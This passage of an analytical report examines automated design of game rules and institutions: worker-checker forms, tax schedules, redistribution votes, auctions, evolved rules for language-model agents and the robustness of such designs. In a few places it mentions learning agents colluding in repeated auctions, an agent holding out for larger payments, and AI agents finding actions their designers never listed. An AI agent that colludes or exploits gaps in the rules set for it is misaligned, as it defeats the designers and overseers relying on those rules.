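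| Workflow search | Roles, order, information and review steps | It runs the agents on tasks | Only an estimate for those agents and tasks |

The methods that guarantee a best answer leave the move order and the players' information fixed. Workflow search can change both, but it can't prove that its answer is best or even that it will last. Logical synthesis can choose the form freely and prove its result, but only when the game is small. For a larger problem, a designer could use workflow search to find a few promising forms and then analyse a simplified version of each with one of the exact methods.

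### A search over the five worker-checker forms

With five forms, a program can solve them all. If the players move in order and see earlier moves, it starts with the last mover and works backwards. It solves the simultaneous form by finding the probabilities that leave both players indifferent, and it solves the public-rate form with the two linear programs above. It then ranks the forms by the checker's payoff, which is the designer's goal in this example.

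Real monitoring takes resources, which the results so far ignore. The last column therefore subtracts 0.5 from the checker's payoff in the one form where it sees the worker's effort.

| Form | Checker's payoff | Checker's payoff with the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Worker decides all | 0 | 0 |
| Simultaneous | 2 | 2 |
| Checker first | 3 | 3 |
| Public rate | 3.67 | **3.67** |
| Worker first | **4** | 3.5 |

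The charge doesn't change how anyone behaves in the worker-first form, because the checker pays it regardless of what the checker does next. The worker is still careful and the checker still trusts it. But the checker's payoff falls from 4 to 3.5, so committing to an inspection rate becomes the best choice. The two forms give the checker the same payoff when the charge is one third.

A program that made one change at a time could miss this. Suppose it starts from the worker-first form, with a payoff of 3.5, and accepts only changes that raise the payoff. Hiding the worker's effort produces the simultaneous form and lowers the payoff to 2. Letting the checker commit in advance to how it will respond to the effort it sees leaves the payoff at 3.5. Neither change raises the payoff alone, so the program stops, although making both would raise it to 3.67. The program would find the better form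 if it also accepted changes that leave the payoff the same, or if it restarted from the simultaneous form, where adding commitment is the best single change.

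## Has automated search found structures that people would not have chosen?

Automated search has so far found such structures only in a modest sense. In the best-supported case, a program found a rule for sharing out the returns on a joint investment, and people preferred it to several rules that other people had designed. But that rule changes only how much each person gets, not who moves first, who sees what or who decides.

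It is easy to call a result counter-intuitive after the fact, so it helps to fix a test beforehand. A find passes if:

1. The search varied the rules, and not only the players' behaviour under fixed rules.
2. People who knew the setting and the goal had proposed something else.
3. The find did better than their proposals in fresh trials that played no part in the search.
4. Someone can explain why it works.

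Comparing the winning structure with those that informed people would choose makes the test harder, since beating a rule that nobody would use in that setting proves little. Fresh trials show whether the winner was lucky. An explanation, such as the one for Braess's paradox, helps distinguish an insight from a quirk of the simulation.

### A divorce rule that burns the painting

An early example of automated mechanism design, by Conitzer and Sandholm, concerns a divorcing couple who own a painting. An arbitrator can give it to either spouse, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse is strongly attached to the painting with probability 0.2 and mildly attached with probability 0.8, and only that spouse knows which. Both have the same possible payoffs:

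| | Keeps the painting | Museum | Other spouse gets it | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly attached | 2 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Strongly attached | 100 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

The arbitrator wants the highest total payoff, and so wants to give the painting to a spouse who is strongly attached to it. But a mildly attached spouse also wants it, and can claim to be strongly attached.

The best deterministic rule gives the painting to the museum if both spouses report mild attachment. If only one reports strong attachment, that spouse gets it, and if both do, the arbitrator burns it.

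Burning the painting when both spouses report strong attachment deters a mildly attached spouse from lying. A mildly attached spouse who claims strong attachment gains 1 if the other reports mild attachment and loses 10 if the other reports strong attachment, for an average of 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 10 = −1.2. A strongly attached spouse who tells the truth gains an average of 0.8 · 50 − 0.2 · 10 = 38. The rule yields a total of 32.5 on average, compared with 21.6 if the painting always goes to the museum. If the rule can use chance, the arbitrator needs to burn the painting in only 45 per cent of the cases where both report strong attachment, and the total rises to 35.1.

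Few arbitrators would think of this, although King Solomon's order to cut the baby in two is similar. The program chose the rule, and the explanation is complete, but the example doesn't compare the rule with proposals from experienced arbitrators. It includes a proof that the rule is best for the assumed payoffs and probabilities instead of a trial. If fewer than one spouse in eleven were strongly attached, the mildly attached would start to lie again.

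### A board game in which three in a row loses

Cameron Browne's program Ludi found the board game Yavalath through automated search in the late 2000s. Ludi recombined parts of existing board games into new rule sets, played the resulting games against itself, and scored them for qualities that make a game interesting.

Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row, unless the same move also makes four. These two short rules create a good deal of tactical depth, because a player can threaten to make four where the opponent's only block completes a line of three, so the opponent loses either way.

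Ludi searched over game forms in the full sense, because it could change the moves as well as the outcomes. Yavalath's rule about three in a row has a clear explanation. People played the game, and a publisher sold it. However, no group of human designers worked on the same task under the same conditions, and whether one game is better than another is partly a matter of taste. Yavalath shows that a search can produce a good rule that nobody had used, but it does not show that informed people would have chosen a worse one.

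### Tax rates that rise, fall and rise again

Taxation has a stronger human benchmark. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the tax rate that maximises social welfare at each income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) · e(z))

G(z) measures how much weight the planner gives to people who earn more than z, α(z) describes the shape of the income distribution, and e(z) is the elasticity, or how strongly incomes respond to tax. If 1 − G is 0.6 and α is 2, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the best rate from 26 per cent to 9 per cent.

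In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to look for better tax rates. Their simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. Agents who earn a lot from building learn to buy materials, and the others learn to gather and sell them. A planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue goes back to all agents in equal shares. The agents and the planner learn at the same time.

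In a simple economy where everyone makes a single decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as Saez's formula. In the larger simulation it did better than the formula, though its lead was smaller with more agents:

| Number of agents | Gain in total utility, weighted towards low incomes | Gain in equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

With four agents, the learned schedule puts its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and above. This shape is odd because real tax systems usually have rates that rise with income, and the formula produced falling rates here. Repeated runs in the same setting gave similar schedules, so the shape isn't an accident of one training run.

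Trade is part of the explanation. When the tax on high incomes goes up, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the gatherers earn less even though their own tax rate hasn't changed. Saez's formula assumes that people don't affect one another in this way. In their preprint of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) estimated an elasticity of about 0.87 from the simulated incomes, but the formula gave the best results with a value of about 3. They used that value in the comparison, which was fair to the formula.

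This explains why the formula falls short but not why these rates do better. Zheng and colleagues write that the environments are too complex for an intuitive explanation of the schedules.

The unusual shape also lets people reduce their tax by earning unevenly from year to year. Suppose, to simplify, that the rate is 60 per cent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 20 per cent on everything else. Someone who earns 160 in each of two years pays 160 in total, while someone who earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second pays only 112. The simulated agents learned to shift income between years like this, but didn't do so under the American schedule, where rates only rise. The planner's schedule still did better, despite the lost revenue.

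Critics have focused on the simulation. Brookings' *Can AI model economic choices?*, which discusses the first version of the project, describes tax rates that "bounce up and down like a camel's back". It argues that an economy of wood, stone and houses is too simple to produce realistic behaviour, and that the agents are far more rational than people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the behaviour that the model leaves out. For example, the agents can't hide income, so they can't evade tax.

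Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) suggest in their review *Deep mechanism design* that few governments would consider the tax project's rates, which exceeded 50 per cent at every income level and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. The review team includes members of the tax project and of the redistribution project described below. *The AI Economist*, a blog post by Salesforce AI Research, the company behind the tax project, notes that the lowest earners still receive more than they pay because the revenue is returned in equal shares.

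The learned schedule did less well in the trial with people than in the simulations. In the first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), human players achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity under it as under Saez's formula. Tacchetti and colleagues call these results "somewhat equivocal". The schedule meets the requirement of differing from what informed people had proposed, but it has not clearly done better outside the simulation, and its shape has not been explained. The search was also narrow, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the brackets, the yearly timing and the equal sharing of revenue, and let the planner choose only the rates.

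Two follow-ups replace the planner with a language model. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems in simulation, including Saez's. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates 100 workers with a small language model and compares its planner with the American schedule and with Saez's formula. Its version of the formula uses an elasticity estimated once, by regression, at the start. Zheng and colleagues found that such an estimate can be far from the value that works best, so beating this version would be weaker evidence than beating theirs. Both comparisons were simulated, so neither can replace a trial with people.

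### A redistribution rule that won votes

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) included trials with people in its search. Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how much to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

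The researchers took three rules from political philosophy:

- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets an equal share.
- **Libertarian:** everyone gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of their own coins that players put in.

Suppose the head player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

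| Rule | Head player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward people who put in nothing, and contributions under this rule fell over time in the experiment. The libertarian rule encourages investment but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player little reason to invest, and without the head player's coins there is less to share.

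To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues recorded how people played and voted, and trained neural networks to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a redistribution rule to win the networks' votes. They tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data and repeated the process.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the final rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins that they put in, but it penalizes free riders sharply by returning almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half. A head player who invests 2 coins out of 10 therefore gets almost nothing back, even though the poorest players have only 2 coins in total.

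In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the program's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order. The group then voted on which rule to use for a few more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Rival to the program's rule | Votes for the program's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
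| Trained human referees | 63.3% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Rule trained on simulated payoff-maximisers | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The human referees are the most useful comparison for the test. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. The referees could take earlier rounds into account, which the program's rule can't do. But they paid the poorer players too little for contributing a large share of their coins, and they were less willing to give the head player a low payout. Another 244 people then compared the referees with the program's rule, in games where the head player had 10 coins and the others had 4.

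The rule trained on simulated payoff-maximisers shows how much the result depends on how players are predicted to act. With unequal starting amounts, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who are the majority. Real head players soon stopped investing, and everyone ended up with less. When all players started with 10 coins, people liked the two rules about equally.

Democratic AI comes closest to passing the whole test. Its search varied the outcome rule and found one that differed from the choices of people with relevant experience and a reason to do well. New players preferred the program's rule, and a simple chart can show how it works. But its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and in the most unequal games it got 47.4 per cent of the votes, with no reliable difference between the two. Its ingredients were also familiar. Koster and colleagues cite earlier evidence that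 people facing such dilemmas favour institutions that punish free riders. The program combined these ingredients in a way that the referees had missed but would have understood.

The researchers also chose the rival rules themselves. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later method, HCMD-zero, that doesn't require researchers to choose rivals. It starts with a random rule, lets people vote between two instances of it, trains a better rule on imitations of those voters, and repeats the cycle. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed.

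### Lending from a pool that can run dry

Koster and co-authors later applied the approach to a common-pool resource. In each round, a planner hands out resources from the pool, and each person decides how much to keep and how much to give back with interest. If people keep too much, the pool shrinks, leaving less for later rounds, and it can run out.

The planner learned to give more when the pool was full, and to temporarily give less to people who hadn't returned enough. People earned more in total than when the planner treated everyone alike or tied each person's allocation to what that person had returned. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule based on the planner's behavior. It worked about as well, and participants liked it better.

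Turning the learned policy into a rule that people can read and test provides unusually good evidence that the explanation is right. The rule itself is less surprising, because temporary penalties that let people return resemble the mild first sanctions in Ostrom's case studies.

### Auctions that nobody can yet explain

Auction design has the clearest standard of success, because theorists have proved which auction raises the most revenue when a single item is for sale. With two or more items, the best design is mostly unknown. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, a neural network called RegretNet recovered the best auctions where they are known, and in some other cases found auctions that raised more revenue than the best available designs.

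Specialists developed the informed proposals here over several decades, so the comparison is demanding. But the result is a network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it earns more. As with other neural auctions, bidders may also be able to gain a little by lying. An auction theorist could look for a simple rule that produces allocations similar to the network's, then try to prove something about that rule.

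Tacchetti and colleagues also simulated auctions in which the same learning bidders met repeatedly. The bidders colluded more often when the winner paid its own bid (a first-price auction) than when it paid the second-highest. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions more competitive. A seller could easily make this change to the game form, and it isn't obvious that more information would make collusion harder. However, the simulation only compared auction rules, and the idea didn't come from a search over information structures.

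### Do evolved rules show that agents should talk less?

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a program to rewrite the rules that a group of language-model agents follow. They report that under the best rules the program produced, the agents almost stopped sending messages and scored more than twice as high as under rules written by people.

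Six agents spend 40 turns on a 6-by-6 grid. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own square and those next to it. Each turn, it can move, gather, deposit, give, attack, steal, send a message or rest. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two agents remain at the end.

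The score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the average completion of the two projects, V is the share of agents that survive, and C measures attacks and thefts on a scale from 0 to 1. Since at most two of the six agents survive, V can't exceed 1/3, and the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

The search started from a hostile list of instructions for agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. It kept three populations of ten lists each and ran for 30 iterations. In each iteration, GPT-OSS-120B rewrote existing lists given their scores, and the program tested each new list in two simulations, with the same model playing the agents. Every five iterations, the best fifth of each population moved to a neighbouring one.

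Kumar and colleagues ran four lists ten times each:

| List of rules | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile starting list | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Human-written: be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

Social actions are messages and gifts. The evolved list has seven rules in strict order of priority. Under the first, an agent carrying anything its team needs must deposit it at once. Under others, it must move towards whatever the team lacks most, broadcast only when it finds at least two needed resources in one place, and avoid conflict unless attacked.

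Kumar and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate better through predictable behaviour than through messages. An agent that sees a teammate carrying wood knows that the teammate will deposit it, so neither has to say anything. This is possible, but the same data fit a simpler explanation. An agent gets only one action per turn, so it can't gather, move or deposit on a turn when it sends a message. Under the human-written rules, which told agents to share where resources were, they spent more than three-fifths of their actions on messages and gifts. That left little time for the work that determines most of the score.

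The record of the search also suggests that near-silence contributed only a small part of the gain:

| Iteration | Score | Productivity | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% |
| 11 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% |
| 18 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% |
| 23 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% |

Between iterations 11 and 18, the score doubled while social actions (messages and gifts) fell only from 33 to 25 per cent of all actions. By iteration 18, agents scored more than twice as much as those with the human-written list. Social actions later fell to almost none, but the score rose by only another 0.06, and some of that gain may have come from the new rule about depositing at once.

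Kumar and colleagues' search varied only what the agents were told to do. The grid, the actions, what each agent could see and the overseer's power stayed the same. In this report's terms, the search evolved a behavioural constitution rather than a governance structure, so the result does not meet the test's first requirement, however good the new rules are.

The comparison with informed proposals is weak as well. "Be helpful, harmless and honest" is general ethical guidance and doesn't explain how to gather wood. Claude was given a description of the environment, including the limit of one action per turn. Kumar and colleagues state that it was also told the objective, but the prompt they print omits the score formula and describes the environment as having no explicit winner. It also limits agents to carrying one resource at a time, whereas their capacity is unlimited in the environment's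 specification. The model that rewrote the lists was given the score, productivity and conflict rate of each list. It was also prompted to consider whether the rules were specific enough, whether they were in the right order and whether agents were wasting turns. Those questions point towards the kind of list that the search then found. A fairer test would give Claude, or a person, the same information and the same number of attempts.

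The evidence from the fresh trials is stronger. Two of the ten runs behind the average of 0.556 come from the search itself, where the list scored 0.577. If both figures are right, the eight new runs averaged about 0.551, far above the other lists. But all eight took place in the environment where the list evolved. The search was also less reliable than its best result suggests. Three single-population runs ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and a second three-population run reached 0.530.

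Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The highest score among the ten runs is given as 0.570, but two of those runs averaged 0.577. One breakdown of the human-written list puts social actions at 42 to 45 per cent instead of 62.2. The reported productivity of 91 per cent is also impossible if each gathering action yields one unit, as specified. Allowing for the agents that the overseer removes, the group has 6 · 10 + 5 · 10 + 4 · 10 + 3 · 10 = 180 actions in total, so it can collect at most 180 of the 300 units it needs, even if the agents never move or deposit anything. The program may have let agents collect several units at once, but then it differs from the published description, and only the code would show how.

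A high score also doesn't mean the group succeeded. Kumar and colleagues define success as finishing both projects with at least one survivor on each team. Finishing both without conflict would give a score of 0.6. The best reported run scored 0.570, which corresponds to 94 per cent productivity, so none of the ten runs met that definition.

A small change to the game form, letting agents send a message and act in the same turn, could distinguish between the two explanations because talking would no longer take time away from work. If the human-written list then scored almost as well as the evolved one, the main problem was that messages used up turns. If agents that rarely talk still did clearly better, predictable behaviour would become the more likely explanation, and the advantage of silence would be surprising.

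## Do the structures found still work when agents or incentives change?

The structures found often stop working when agents or incentives change. A search picks the game form that scores best against its model of the agents, and that form may leave no margin for error if the model is wrong.

### How the winner of the small search fails

The search over the worker and checker forms chose a public inspection rate of one in three, the lowest rate at which the worker takes care. That rate was calculated assuming that undetected sloppy work gives the worker a payoff of 3. If the payoff is 4 instead, sloppy work at the same inspection rate gives the worker 4 · 2/3 = 2.67 on average, compared with 2 for careful work. The worker then stops taking care, and the checker's payoff falls from 3.67 to 0.33. The form in which the checker sees the worker's effort still gives the checker 3.5 after the cost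 of monitoring, because sloppy work can't go undetected.

That form's own weak point is the checker's payoff from repairing sloppy work. The table shows what the checker gets in each case.

| Form | Original payoffs | Undetected sloppy work pays the worker 4 | Repairing sloppy work gives the checker −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rate of one in three | 3.67 | 0.33 | 3.67 |
| Public rate of one in two | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
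| Worker first, with the monitoring cost | 3.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Checker first | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rate of one in two lowers the checker's payoff by only 0.17 if the original payoffs are right, and it still works in both of the other cases. It is a better choice than one in three if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that undetected sloppy work has a payoff of 4. But a program that maximises the payoff for a single set of numbers will never select it.

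An estimate that is right on average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true payoff is 3 and the program's estimate is equally likely to be 2.9 or 3.1. With the high estimate, the program sets a rate of 35 per cent and the checker gets 3.65. With the low estimate, it sets a rate of 31 per cent, which is slightly too low, and the checker gets 0.31. The program predicts about 3.67 on average, but the checker averages 1.98.

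The more game forms a program compares, the more likely the model is to overstate the value of the one that scores best. New trials won't reveal the error if they make the same mistake as the model. For example, simulating a thousand more workers with a payoff of 3 would have confirmed the one-in-three rate.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic policy in 1976. Patterns in past data reflect how people behaved under past policies, so they may no longer hold when the policy changes. Suppose a program learns from records of the checker-first form, in which the checker always inspects and the worker is always careful. If the program treats care as a fixed habit, it will recommend dropping the inspections and predict that the checker will get 4, but the checker will get 0. Modelling the worker's preferences instead of its habits, as Lucas's argument suggests, would prevent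 this mistake. It wouldn't help if the preferences change, as they may when a developer replaces the model behind an AI agent.

### Evolved rules and deliberated rules

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested how well evolved rules work when incentives change. They ran 180 simulations with the same model, group size and kind of overseer as Kumar and colleagues' earlier study. Some groups had no rules. Others wrote their own. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and the group voted without debate, adopting those that won a majority. A third set followed fixed rules that a program had evolved beforehand using the earlier study's method.

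The score again combines productivity, survival and conflict, and can't exceed about 0.6. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Environment | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly led in the first two environments, but the differences in trading could be due to chance. Agents in this version of the grid world could send a message and act in the same turn, so the evolved rules didn't lead there by saving turns that other agents spent talking. The comparison didn't include the human-written list from the original study, so it doesn't show why that list did badly.

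In the public goods game, each player receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among the surviving players. Players can also spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the target. Agents following the evolved rules contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will, and spend one token to punish a player who contributed less.

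Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier to 1 and to 0.75 without changing the evolved rules. They describe keeping one's tokens as the rational choice at 0.75, but it was already the rational choice at 1.5 for a selfish player in a single round. With six players, each token put in the pool returned 0.25 tokens to its contributor at 1.5 and 0.125 at 0.75. The difference is that contributing produced a net gain for the group at 1.5 and a net loss at 0.75.

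At 0.75 the evolved rules came last, with 0.477 compared with 0.536 for the deliberated rules. Their own score hadn't fallen, though, because of how the study measures productivity. It divides the players' average wealth by what each would have earned over 40 rounds if everyone had contributed everything at the current multiplier. That benchmark is 600 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 but only 300 at 0.75. Multiplying productivity by the benchmark gives the actual wealth:

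| Multiplier | | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Score | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| | Tokens per player | 284 | 338 | 444 |
| 1 | Score | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| | Tokens per player | 261 | 292 | 300 |
| 0.75 | Score | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| | Tokens per player | 251 | 263 | 226 |

(The scores at 1.5 come from a new set of runs and differ slightly from those above.)

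Under the evolved rules, wealth fell by about half while the score stayed almost the same. The deliberating groups also became poorer, although their score rose by 0.156. At 0.75 they did better than the groups with evolved rules, but worse than if they had kept all their tokens, which would have left an average of 300, allowing for the players that the overseer removes.

With a multiplier of 1, contributions only move tokens between players, so every group should average 300, but groups without rules averaged 261. Punishment is the only action in the published rules that destroys tokens, and the detailed tables list no punishment in any public goods run. But the overall scores are slightly lower than the listed productivity and survival imply, by about as much as the unlisted punishment would subtract. The agents without rules probably spent almost 60 tokens per game on punishing one another.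 If so, part of the evolved rules' advantage came from avoiding these losses.

None of the 30 deliberating groups in the main comparison proposed a rule telling agents to punish others at their own expense. Ten of the groups were made up of traders, who had no action for punishing anyone. Niranjani and colleagues think a self-governing group is reluctant to impose sanctions on its own members. But 29 of the groups adopted other penalties, such as a smaller share of resources, though the program did not carry them out.

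The prompts may also explain some of the difference. Niranjani and colleagues gave the evolutionary search the scoring formula and told it that full contribution was best for the group. They also prompted the model that judged candidate rules to consider free-riding and the strategic use of punishment. The deliberating agents had the rules of the game, including the option to punish, but not the formula or those hints.

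The experiment shows that rules tuned to one multiplier can do harm at another, but not that evolution must produce such rules. Every trial in the search used a multiplier of 1.5, so limiting contributions to multipliers above 1 would have brought no benefit. Varying the multiplier during the search would have rewarded that condition. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a first set of rules and then letting the agents amend it, but they haven't yet tested this.

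### What does robustness cost?

Varying the trials protects only against changes the designer thought to include. In robust mechanism design, economists look for rules that still work when the designer is wrong about some part of the setting, usually by giving up some performance.

Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust Mechanism Design*, object that the field assumes too much common knowledge among the players and the planner. They allow for a wider range of beliefs that players might hold about one another. The rule for dividing a divorcing couple's painting shows why this matters. A mildly attached spouse was honest only because the other was likely enough to be strongly attached. The arbitrator can remove this dependence as follows:

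- If both spouses report mild attachment, the museum gets the painting.
- If only one reports strong attachment, that spouse gets it 11 times in 12, and otherwise the arbitrator burns it.
- If both report strong attachment, the museum gets it five times in six, and otherwise the arbitrator burns it.

Honesty is now at least as good as lying whatever the other spouse reports, so neither needs to guess what the other will report. The average total payoff is 33.3, compared with 35.1 for the best rule that relies on correct beliefs. But the new rule still depends on the payoffs. If keeping the painting were worth 3 to a mildly attached spouse instead of 2, lying would again bring a higher payoff than honesty.

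A designer may also not know everything an agent can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and judges each contract by the worst that could happen if the agent has others. Suppose the one known action produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25. Paying the agent a quarter of the output just covers this cost and leaves the principal with 75. But the agent gains nothing from this work, so it would switch to any action that cost it nothing and produced even a little, which could leave the principal with almost nothing.

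If the principal pays half the output, the agent gains 25 from the known action. It will switch only to an action that brings it at least as much, and such an action must produce at least 50, so the principal is sure of at least 25. But if the agent has no other action, the principal gets only 50 instead of 75. Carroll shows that, under very general conditions, the contract with the best guarantee is linear, like this one. Linear contracts could suit AI agents, which may find actions that nobody listed.

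Preparing for the worst case can be too cautious if the designer has some idea of how wrong the model might be. *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) proposes a measure of robustness that relates the degree of error to what a mechanism can achieve. The public inspection rate is an example of such a trade-off. If the checker allows for a payoff of up to 4 from undetected sloppy work, it needs a rate of 50 per cent and gets 3.5. If it allows for a payoff of up to 10, it needs a rate of 80 per cent and gets 3.2. If it allows for any payoff, however large, it has to inspect every time and gets 3, as in the checker-first form.

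These methods still require a model, because the designer has to decide which facts are certain and which are in doubt. The checker's guarantee of 3, for example, fails if an inspection can miss sloppy work. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2019), a review of the field, presents these methods as complements to the traditional approach, in which the designer assigns probabilities to the possibilities.

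### Steering agents that learn

Agents that learn by trial and error may settle on a bad equilibrium even when the designer's model is right. Suppose two agents each choose between an old and a new data format. An agent that uses the old format gets 2 whatever the other does. If both use the new one, each gets 4, but an agent that uses it alone gets 0. If both start with the old format, neither has a reason to switch alone.

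A mediator can promise to pay 3 to any agent that uses the new format while the other uses the old one. The new format is then better for each agent whichever format the other uses, so both learn to use it. Once they do, the mediator no longer has to pay anything.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, apply this idea to any game that agents play repeatedly. They assume only that the agents have no regret, meaning that over time each does almost as well on average as it could have done with the best single strategy. No fixed total budget is enough if play goes on long enough, but the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. Ignoring constants, halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds if the mediator sees the agents' full strategies. If the mediator sees only what happens along the path of play in a game tree,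 it takes 256 times as many, and the largest single payment also has to grow.

Because the payments fade, they can only lead agents to behaviour that is already an equilibrium. For example, they couldn't keep the worker careful and the checker trusting in the simultaneous form, because a trusted worker gains 1 by being sloppy and the mediator would have to pay at least 1 in every round. Letting the checker see the worker's effort achieves this outcome without payments.

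Zhang and colleagues' mediator needs to know the agents' payoffs. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) removes this requirement by letting the mediator learn about the payoffs from how the agents respond to payments. A checker with an inspection rate of one in three could similarly learn about a worker's payoffs by offering a bonus for careful work. If the worker takes care only when the bonus reaches 0.67, undetected sloppy work must be worth 4 to it, and the checker can correct its inspection rate. Learning the payoffs ten times more precisely takes about 100 times as many rounds.

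The method requires agents to keep a separate learning record for each situation the mediator announces, and their payoffs must stay the same. If a developer replaces the agents with a new model, the mediator may have to start again. An agent that understood the method might also hold out for a larger bonus, behavior that the no-regret assumption largely rules out.

### Can language models stand in for people?

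Designers often use language models to predict how people will behave under new rules, because testing every candidate set of rules on people would take too long. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) report some of the best results. They gave GPT-4o prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and chose the mixture of prompts that best matched how people had played one simple game. They then created 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them.

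On average, the tuned agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium theory. Prompts without a theory behind them, such as personality types, sometimes matched one version of the original game but failed on others. Manning and Horton preregistered the experiments and disclose a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot. Their results concern how people play a simple game for the first time, but a designer usually needs to know how people will behave once they are used to the rules.

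In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that models' resemblance to people can disappear with repetition. He tested twelve fairly small open models on classic experiments. In a public goods game, eight of eleven models started with contributions close to people's, but none ended that way. People's contributions typically fall from about half of their tokens to 15 per cent, while seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the start. A simple formula for players who match others' contributions followed the human pattern better, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent.

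A program that relied on these models would also have misjudged the value of an option to punish. That option raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment.

Some models hardly responded to incentives. In one test, an agent could either accept an offer or receive 40 points by refusing it. One model accepted every offer, even when it was only 10 points. Only one of the twelve models switched from refusing to accepting at the right point, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. A designer can't use models like these to judge a new payment rule, even if they behave like people under the old one. Koster and colleagues reduced this risk by returning to real players after each round of their search.

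### Will the next model behave like the last?

If the agents in the final system are language models, the designer can test those models in advance. But the results may not apply to the models that replace them.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. The models were similar at coordinating and at reasoning about opponents, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also changed between versions, falling from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but rising from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The fall at OpenAI was mainly among its small models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time.

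A test that ends too soon can also miss differences between agents. When players knew that a game would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

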